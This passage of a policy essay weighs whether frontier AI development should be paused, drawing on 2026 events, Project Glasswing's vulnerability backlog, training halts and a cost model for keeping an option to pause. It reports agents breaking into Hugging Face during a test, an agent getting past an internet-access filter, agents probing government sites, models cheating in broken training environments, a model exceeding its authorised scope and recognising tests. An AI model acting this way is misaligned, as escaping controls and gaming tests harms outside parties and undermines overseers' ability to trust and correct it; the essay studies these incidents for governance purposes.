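American states have moved faster. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which adds independent audits, both start in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours (24 in some cases), and submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* guide, current guidance makes these summaries quarterly, which is slightly more often than task length doubles. New York's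 attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

A reporting duty can keep up with new models because it doesn't need rewriting for each one. Changing what the law requires takes much longer. Governments can also act quickly when they already have the power to do so. In 2026, for example, the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

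### More flaws than people can fix

How far people have fallen behind is easiest to measure in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

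Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is and write a report. The project's maintainers then write, test and release a patch, and users have to install it. Anthropic hired six security firms to help with the first steps. Anthropic's dashboards of May 2026 and November 2026 show that few flaws get to the end of this process.

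| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 23 weeks, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 149 a week. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

This is only a rough estimate. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are false alarms. The security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without that check. It also removed many duplicates from the November count (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable.

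Writing the patch doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Organisations that fix their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

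AI and money can both help with patching. Many Glasswing partners have Mythos Preview write their patches (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, but a person still has to approve every patch in its own security product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

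In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic was following the industry's usual practice of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that attackers can't use it before a patch exists. By November it had published details of flaws in widely used software such as Linux and OpenSSL, and outsiders can check those details. They still have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for the partners' ten thousand flaws.

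In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. At their current pace, maintainers would still be far from clearing the backlog by then, between December 2026 and June 2027. Better models also add to the backlog by finding more flaws. The 271 flaws Mozilla found were more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6.

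Extra time would clearly be useful here, because people already know what work they need to do. They need to do it before attackers get such a model, and a developer can give them some of that time by restricting access, as Anthropic did, without pausing training. The restriction stops helping once another developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

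There is much less evidence about the wider effects of faster AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), published with the Forecasting Research Institute, was a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions. They considered a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Both groups thought this was unlikely, especially the superforecasters. When METR asked them to assume that AI could outdo people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability rose from 8 to 18 per cent, close to the experts' 20.5 per cent.

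The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, which they expected to cause massive change. Superforecasters doubted this, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

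METR calls the results only suggestive. Eighteen people took part, the experts were not a representative sample, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. The participants also answered before Mythos Preview existed and before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Energy consumption is also a poor measure of some of the harms, since a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would barely change it.

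### Slow adoption

The superforecasters' doubts resemble an argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption is often slow even when invention is fast. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity a "normal" technology too, so they aren't claiming that AI will be unimportant. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, society may already have the time that a pause is supposed to provide.

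Favaro and Clark concede part of this, writing that even with full recursive self-improvement, slow steps elsewhere would still set the pace of change most people feel.

A pause might also be wasted, because institutions often act only after something has happened. Amodei says it was hard to persuade policymakers to take AI seriously while it looked like an ordinary consumer technology, and that Mythos Preview's hacking ability changed the debate. He also thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. During a quiet pause, legislators would see no new dangers and might turn to other subjects. This is a good argument against an early pause with no agreed work to do, but a weaker one when the work is already waiting, as with patches.

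The argument from slow adoption works well for harms that require many people to adopt AI. Mass unemployment is one, because thousands of employers would each have to reorganise their work. Other harms need only one capable system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so the break-in didn't depend on anyone adopting them. Someone planning a biological attack would need access to only one sufficiently capable model. Some harms are in between. Amodei worries about governments using AI for mass surveillance, which a single government could adopt by itself.

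Slow adoption can make things worse when a harm needs only one AI system, because defending against it may still require everyone to act. An attacker needs one model and one unpatched flaw, whereas every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society more resilient to such risks, partly by helping defenders use AI. Glasswing did this by giving defenders the model first. This worked well for Mozilla, but volunteers who were already asking for fewer reports are in a much weaker position.

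Job losses are a weaker reason to pause AI development than cyber or biological attacks, because governments can collect better statistics and set up wage insurance while development continues. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have years to adjust both.

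## What the time gained would be used for

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

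The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to use the time for alignment with human values, interpretability (the science of understanding what happens inside AI models), more testing and what he calls operational excellence. Whether a delay was worthwhile depends on which jobs it was meant to finish and what evidence would show that they were finished.

### Four uses

Operational excellence means running the development process without avoidable mistakes. It includes repairing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. If the automatic test in a programming task rejects every correct solution, a model can score only by cheating, and training makes cheating more likely. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei admits that imperfect filtering of broken environments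 helped cause incidents at Anthropic that resembled the attack on Hugging Face but were less serious.

A developer can test its filter for faulty environments by planting some among the real ones. If the filter catches 190 of 200 planted faults, it probably catches about 95 per cent of faults like them. If it has also removed 1,900 faulty environments from the real set, about 100 remain. The true number could be higher, because real faults may be subtler than planted ones.

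An obvious use of the time for alignment is to repeat Chen and colleagues' work on known kinds of bad behaviour with frontier models and trials that last for days. The work would succeed if both the model and its successor also behaved better on tests that nobody used during it. GPT-6 Astra's clean record on the forbidden-shortcut test comes close to this standard, but Astra often seems to recognise tests.

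Interpretability could help with this problem. Researchers record the activity inside a network, look for patterns that correspond to particular ideas, and strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the network's behaviour changes. If they found the pattern for "this is a test", they could suppress it and run the tests again. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good behaviour had depended partly on detecting the test. Amodei writes that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models. Time matters because researchers may have to redo part of this work for each new model.

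A blind trial would test whether the methods work. One team trains ten models and gives five of them a hidden goal, and a second team has to pick out those five by examining the networks. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. The second team should also do better than people who can only talk to the models, since otherwise examining the networks has added nothing. Even if the second team succeeds, a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

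More time for testing allows longer trials, and it allows a second team to test the same model independently. The overlap between the two teams' findings gives a rough idea of what both missed. If the first finds a flaws, the second finds b, and m of them are the same, then

estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose two teams search the same AI system for flaws, and one finds 20 and the other 15. If 12 of these are the same, the estimated total is 25, and the teams have found 23 of them. If only three are the same, the estimate is 100, and they have found 32. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that no flaw is much harder to find than the others, so the estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same flaws. Still, a developer could decide in advance to keep testing until the estimated number of missed flaws is small.

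Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that good operations will be enough to make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he thinks Anthropic could fix its operations, but that if the problems go well beyond this, "things look rather grim for everyone". Of the four uses, his objection applies more to alignment and interpretability, because research can fail however much time it gets. Repairing environments and running more tests mostly take labour, so more time should reliably produce more of both.

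A developer therefore needs to know what it will do if the answer is bad. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would find this out in time.

### The interruptions of 2026

Developers have already stopped or delayed parts of their work several times, for between two weeks and about four months. These interruptions give some idea of what companies do with the time, although none was the coordinated pause that Favaro and Clark had in mind.

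The longest delay was to the release of a finished model. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote on X in October that this probably meant losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. In the meantime, the organisations in Project Glasswing used the model to repair their software. This is the clearest case of a delay with a specific purpose, and outsiders can count some of the patches. However, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Holding back a release also doesn't slow the training of the next model.

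OpenAI's first halts followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company said it had paused some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The implied condition for restarting was that its safeguards worked in the smaller runs that continued in the meantime. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after the large run restarted.

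Anthropic's halt that month was more selective. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped outside hacking tests. This was a sensible way to deal with the broken environments Amodei later described, because a company can remove a faulty task without stopping the rest of its training. However, a selective pause helps only with faults that somebody already suspects.

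On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to control its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Tool use means letting a model run programs or operate other systems. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

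The September escape suggests that the August work left at least one hole. It may also suggest that OpenAI had become better at responding, since it stopped the run and disclosed the incident within days, whereas in May it noticed agents reaching the internet and did not follow up properly. A single incident cannot show which matters more, but it does show that a company can finish the work it set itself during a halt and still miss something.

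"Confident" is also a vague condition for restarting. OpenAI had a more specific reason for a later decision, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal. A requirement to stay within scope can at least be turned into a pass mark. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the essay sets no numerical threshold or timeline and names no body to enforce the commitment.

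### Anthropic's postponed training run

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Tech Trenches, the pause on releases will last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, have improved.

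The internal delay may matter more for recursive self-improvement than the hold on releases. A model that customers can't use may still write code and run experiments for Anthropic's researchers, but it can contribute less to its successor if Anthropic has not fully deployed it internally. The 14-day waiting period Anthropic announced at the same time has the same purpose.

Barkha Mathur gives the fullest account of the work in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, in the Business Standard. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Most of the work she describes is about security.

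| Reported work | Main purpose | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues | Security | Hired attackers no longer reach the models' weights |
| Highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models | Security | The same, including attackers who start with an ordinary employee's access |
| Replacing outside software with Anthropic's own | Security | Fewer serious flaws, including in the replacements |
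| Better training environments and pretraining data | Alignment | The next model behaves better on tests that nobody used in the work |
| Checking new algorithms for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training | Alignment and monitoring | Anthropic rejects or changes some that would have improved performance |

The reports describe the work, and the last column lists tests that would fit it. Only the first row has a published number, 18,000 issues. The count does not show how many of them would have helped someone steal a model. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, Anthropic would probably have found many of these issues anyway, and the delay mainly freed people to fix them sooner.

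Better security protects the time gained by a delay, because a thief who copied the weights or training methods could continue from where Anthropic had stopped. It doesn't make a model behave any better. It also makes sense to improve security before training a more capable model, which would be more worth stealing.

Progress on alignment is harder to demonstrate within the delay. If Anthropic improves its pretraining data, it will learn the full effect only after training a large model on that data. It can test the data on small models first, but the results may not carry over to large ones. Wen and colleagues found that a method that had worked very well on a small model made almost no difference when they tried it with Claude Sonnet 4. So in January Anthropic will be able to say how many security issues it has fixed, but it will have much less evidence about alignment when it decides whether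 to start the run.

The 100 or more additional employees cannot have contributed much to the results Anthropic announced in November, because they were only then changing jobs. Pretraining specialists can probably learn to check pretraining data quickly, but take longer to become useful in interpretability. A six-week delay may end just as they start to be useful there.

A six-week delay matters in this industry. Mathur reports that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. But six weeks is also far less than the extra year or two that Amodei himself thinks alignment research needs.

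### Doubts about the delay

Infobae had objected in September that Anthropic promised only to let others inspect it, while slowing down depended on rivals and governments. The postponed run partly answers this objection, but Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the postponement happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough.

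Some evidence for the delay predates the announcement. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, said the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. Given the legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The prospectus doesn't show how long the run would have been delayed anyway. Large training runs can start late because chips, data or code are not ready, and a company could present such a delay as caution.

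The other complaint is that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases are consistent with Amodei's proposal, which was never for a halt. They also don't show that the training delay was false, since the company could release models it had already trained. But new releases bring in money for the next run, and they take up the time of people who test models and write safeguards, which leaves fewer people free for the work that the delay was supposed to allow.

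### What embedded evaluators could settle

Somebody inside the company could check many of the facts behind these doubts. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting access to a developer's offices and systems, are meant to do this. Amodei proposed them in September as the first step of his plan, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November.

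Access matters because outsiders can see so little. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. An evaluator inside could look at the schedule for Anthropic's chips, read planning messages from before the delay, note when pretraining began, and ask the reassigned employees what they now do. They could also check a random sample of the 18,000 security issues to estimate how many are serious, which would be far more informative than the total. If 12 of 300 were serious, about 720 of the 18,000 would be, give or take a few hundred.

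Amodei acknowledges that long safety reports are no substitute for such checks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Under his proposal, the evaluators can publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

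How well this works depends on what counts as sensitive. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research shows the risk, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Planning messages and chip schedules would reveal a lot to a competitor, so the public might see little more than the evaluators' verdict on the delay. Evaluators also need access to the most restricted clusters to know what is running there, but Mowshowitz says the access given so far appears to fall short of "employee-like", because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

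Even with complete access, an evaluator could establish that Anthropic checked its training environments but not that the next model will be safe, because nobody yet has a reliable test for that. If the condition for restarting is that Anthropic is satisfied, an evaluator could confirm that its managers are satisfied but could not tell whether their satisfaction is justified.

Evaluators also cannot make a company wait. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This seems right about a company determined to go ahead, although publicity can hurt too, particularly when the company has just sold shares to the public. The law Amodei proposed in November would go beyond publicity and let regulators block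 the training or internal use of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable.

### People, compute and a stated goal

A pause helps only if it changes what people and computers do. The earlier example of how a gap opens shows how much this matters, though its numbers are invented. The dangerous capability arrives after 12 months, with 9.6 months' worth of safety work still to do, and AI makes safety work 1.2 times as fast as before. Suppose the company pauses long enough to finish the safety work before the capability arrives.

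| What happens during the pause | Length of pause needed |
|---|---|
| Safety staff carry on as before, and capabilities research stops | 8 months |
| The company doubles its safety staff, which makes their work 1.6 times as fast, and capabilities research stops | 5 months |
| Safety staff carry on as before, and capabilities researchers find ideas that save half a month later for every month of pause | 16 months |

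The last row applies only if the pause begins early enough for those ideas to be useful. It describes overhang, which occurs when a company postpones a training run but leaves its researchers in their existing roles. Moving them to safety work speeds up safety research and slows capabilities research. Anthropic's reassignment of more than 100 people is therefore a better sign than the postponed date alone.

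A postponed run also leaves thousands of chips free. Alignment researchers could use them for long trials on the strongest existing models. If the company instead gives the chips to AI agents that look for better training methods, capabilities research might even speed up during the pause. Press accounts of Anthropic's delay give a figure for staff but not for compute. An embedded evaluator could supply the compute figure.

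The work also needs a goal specific enough that people can tell if it hasn't been met. OpenAI proposed in September that developers prepare a safety case before training. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones that people can test. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to write safety cases.

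For a large reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the agents will not attack anyone outside the company. One supporting claim could be that they can't reach the internet, and the evidence would be that skilled attackers and the company's best existing model both tried to get out and failed. Another could be that monitors will raise an alarm within ten minutes of an escape, even when the model writes nothing incriminating in its reasoning. A third could be that the person on duty can stop the whole run at once. The escape on 20 September would have disproved the first supporting claim, and whether training could continue would have depended on how good the evidence was for the other two.

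A case like this sets out the work to be done during a pause and the conditions for ending it. Staff know which experiments are missing, and the company can't restart just because a set date has passed. The case also shows when a pause isn't working, since a claim that is no better supported after three months probably needs a different approach.

A safety case made before training also has weaknesses. Nobody can test the model before it is trained, so the evidence has to come from its predecessors and from the barriers around it. If the new model turns out much more capable than expected, the evidence may no longer apply, and the company would have to stop partway and revise the case. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about convincing but wrong safety assessments also applies, especially if AI agents write most of the argument. The company making the case would also be the one that wants to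 start training. Embedded evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their objections, but Anthropic's commitment does not give them the right to stop the run.

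## Going ahead, pausing now, or keeping the option to pause

Since embedded evaluators can't stop a training run, the company still decides whether to start it. Governments could leave that decision to the company, order a pause now, or let development continue while they build the means to stop it later. Favaro and Clark want the third option. Which policy is best depends on how likely the danger is, how much warning there will be, and what people would lose from a delay.

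### Two open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a ban on all AI research, or on products already on the market. Hundreds of people in AI and technology signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023).

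No pause followed. Companies kept speeding up and spent heavily on infrastructure, and governments did not impose a moratorium. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause, but nobody had a system for verifying one.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asked for that system first. It called on Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its two main reasons were that automated research might improve AI faster than people can learn to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the full text.

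The signatories all worked at frontier AI companies. The letter had 1,224 signatures after a day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. By one rough count using staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

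The letter's request was modest enough that people who disagree about the danger could support it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed because he thinks humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who opposes a stop, also signed. Dean Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

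### What the option is worth

The option to pause is worth the effort of keeping if people are uncertain about the danger now and expect to learn more while they can still act. A refundable train ticket is similar. It costs more than an ordinary one, and the extra money is well spent if you might fall ill before the journey, but wasted if you are certain to travel or would find out too late to get a refund.

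Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that AI development is heading for a disaster that would cause a loss of 100. A pause causes a loss of 10 but halves the loss from the disaster. Building the option to pause causes a loss of 1. If the danger is real, there is a 70 per cent chance that a warning arrives in time. If there is no danger, there is a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Whoever holds the option pauses after any warning, including a false alarm.

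| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Pause now | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the option | 73 | 2 | 16.2 |

The 73 is the loss of 1 from keeping the option plus the average of a loss of 60 in the 70 per cent of cases with a warning and 100 in the other 30 per cent. If there is no danger, keeping the option still loses 1, and false alarms add another 1 on average. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 73 + 0.8 × 2 = 16.2, which is 3.8 less than for either alternative. The option would therefore be worth keeping even if the loss from keeping it rose from 1 to as much as 4.8.

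With the other numbers unchanged, going ahead has the lowest expected loss if the chance of danger is below about 7 per cent, and pausing now has the lowest if it is above about 38 per cent. Between those figures, keeping the option to pause is best. People who put the chance of danger at 10 per cent and people who put it at 35 per cent could therefore both sensibly sign *Pacing the Frontier*, even though they disagree about much else.

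### Late warnings and ignored ones

The warnings don't have to be very good. If the chance of a timely warning is d, the expected loss from keeping the option is 21.8 − 8d, which is below 20 as long as d is above about 22 per cent. The threshold is this low because acting on a real warning avoids a loss of 50 and adds a loss of only 10.

But a warning can also come too late for a pause to do as much good. If a pause after a warning prevents only a quarter of the loss instead of half, the expected cost rises to 19.7, and the option loses most of its advantage.

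Suppose a warning arrives six months before a dangerous model does. Governments that have already agreed on inspections and legal powers might need three months to start a pause, which would be soon enough, while governments starting from nothing might need two years. If AI research were four times as fast, the six months would shrink to six weeks, and even the prepared governments would be too late. Faster progress is therefore a reason to build the option early, but it also makes the option less likely to work.

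One serious warning may already have come. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would leave until between March and September 2027 to prepare. Rodriguez adds that a warning based on a model's dangerous abilities comes only once the model exists, and by then hackers could steal it or it might try to escape.

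Leaders also have to act on the warnings. In the example, the option to pause is worth having if they act on more than about 21 per cent of them. The record so far is mixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. But Rodriguez reports that testers later told OpenAI they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

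The two weaknesses multiply. If warnings catch 40 per cent of real dangers and leaders act on 40 per cent of those warnings, only 16 per cent of real dangers lead to a pause. The option is then no longer worth keeping, even though each figure is well above its own threshold. False alarms could make this worse over time. Bostrom, who has written on the timing of AI, warns that if people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they lose credibility and others may ignore the next warning.

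The option could also become an excuse for doing nothing now. A company that believes somebody else can stop the industry in an emergency may spend less on safety. In the example, if having the option raised the chance of danger from 20 per cent to just over 25 per cent, that would be enough for it to do more harm than good. Nobody has measured whether companies behave this way. Anthropic endorsed the letter in July and still announced a postponed training run in November, which is mild evidence that they don't. A sensible precaution is to demand safety work from companies now, whatever happens to the option.

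### Preparation that is hard to regret

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, argue for preparing even without certainty that the danger is real. They break the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to pace is a good response.

Fist and Khan mention a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. They thought it was unclear how much automation was speeding up AI progress, and they accept that shortages of compute or good ideas could keep progress at its current rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast makes the acceleration harder to doubt, but it doesn't show how far the acceleration will go.

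They begin their account of the risks with Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and companies. They write that if research accelerated enough, jumps in ability of that size might come every week or even every day. Defenders would then face the next jump before they had dealt with the last. They are particularly worried about engineered viruses, because protective equipment and other defences may take longer to develop than an attack.

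They also worry that faster progress could give AI companies too much power. Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI improved twice as fast, a model held back for three months would be as far ahead of public models as one held back for six months is now. A company could use that advantage for hacking or persuasion, for example.

Fist and Khan take the benefits of AI seriously, so they recommend "low-regret" policies, which do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. In the invented example, someone who kept the option to pause would have lost 2 if there was no danger, whereas someone who paused immediately would have lost 10. Fist and Khan also suggest that good preparation might allow AI to advance faster and spread more widely than it does today, because society could manage the risks.

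How much governments might regret preparing for a pause depends on what they build. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wants companies to disclose more about their training runs, their internal use of models and the pace of progress. Legislators could use that information even if nobody ever pauses. An international body that could shut down data centres would be riskier, since a government might abuse it or refuse to give it up. The example's figure of 1 is reasonable for better reporting but perhaps too low for an enforcement system.

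A low-regret policy can still look bad in hindsight if the danger is real. In the example, keeping the option to pause then leads to a loss of 73, compared with 60 for pausing immediately. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcome could reasonably prefer to pause now.

### The case for stopping at once

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop immediately, without waiting for one another. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September proposal for pacing as an offer to slow to 50, when he thought the only safe choice was to stop the car.

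Häggström is even more critical of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. This estimate generously assumes that Anthropic makes no progress on the next model during the waits, and Häggström thinks six generations may be too many. Amodei would accept a longer wait only if competitors had to do the same. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

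The fog represents the assumption that nobody can see the danger coming. If so, d is zero, and keeping the option to pause leads to a loss of 21.8 in the example, which is worse than either going ahead or pausing now. Häggström also thinks catastrophe is the likely result of Amodei's plan, so his estimate of the risk is far above 38 per cent, the level at which pausing immediately becomes the policy with the smallest loss.

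People who are unsure what to believe might also favour pausing now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who supports a global ban on advanced AI, thought the July letter was too mild. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at more than 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, it would close immediately. Someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 10 and 90 per cent should act on a probability of 50 per cent. In the example, pausing now then has an expected loss of 35, compared with 37.5 for keeping the option. This gives Soares's argument some support, but the difference is small because warnings could still help people judge which experts are right.

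A complete stop might also prevent more than half of the loss. If it prevented 90 per cent and still caused a loss of 10 itself, keeping the option to pause would be the better choice only if it caught about 61 per cent of dangers, instead of 22 per cent. But a stop that lasted until researchers had solved alignment would probably cause a far greater loss than a short pause.

Mowshowitz has moved towards this position. In July he wrote that, until the attack on Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing everyone to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. He preferred moving people into safety work and stopping individual companies that failed safety requirements. After the attack, he thought OpenAI might have to halt to fix severe misalignment. By December, Häggström counted him and the programmer Vitalik Buterin as allies in a debate over the policy "Stop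 Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which the writer Scott Alexander had criticised.

Mowshowitz also disputes Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would overtake American companies, but Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make this risk manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part. The question is useful because it separates two objections to a pause. Fear of rivals is a reason to build better means of coordination, but someone who would reject even a universal pause must think AI's benefits are too valuable to delay.

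Pausing too early is also dangerous, because if the pause achieves nothing visible, people may conclude that pauses are pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good.

### What a delay would cost

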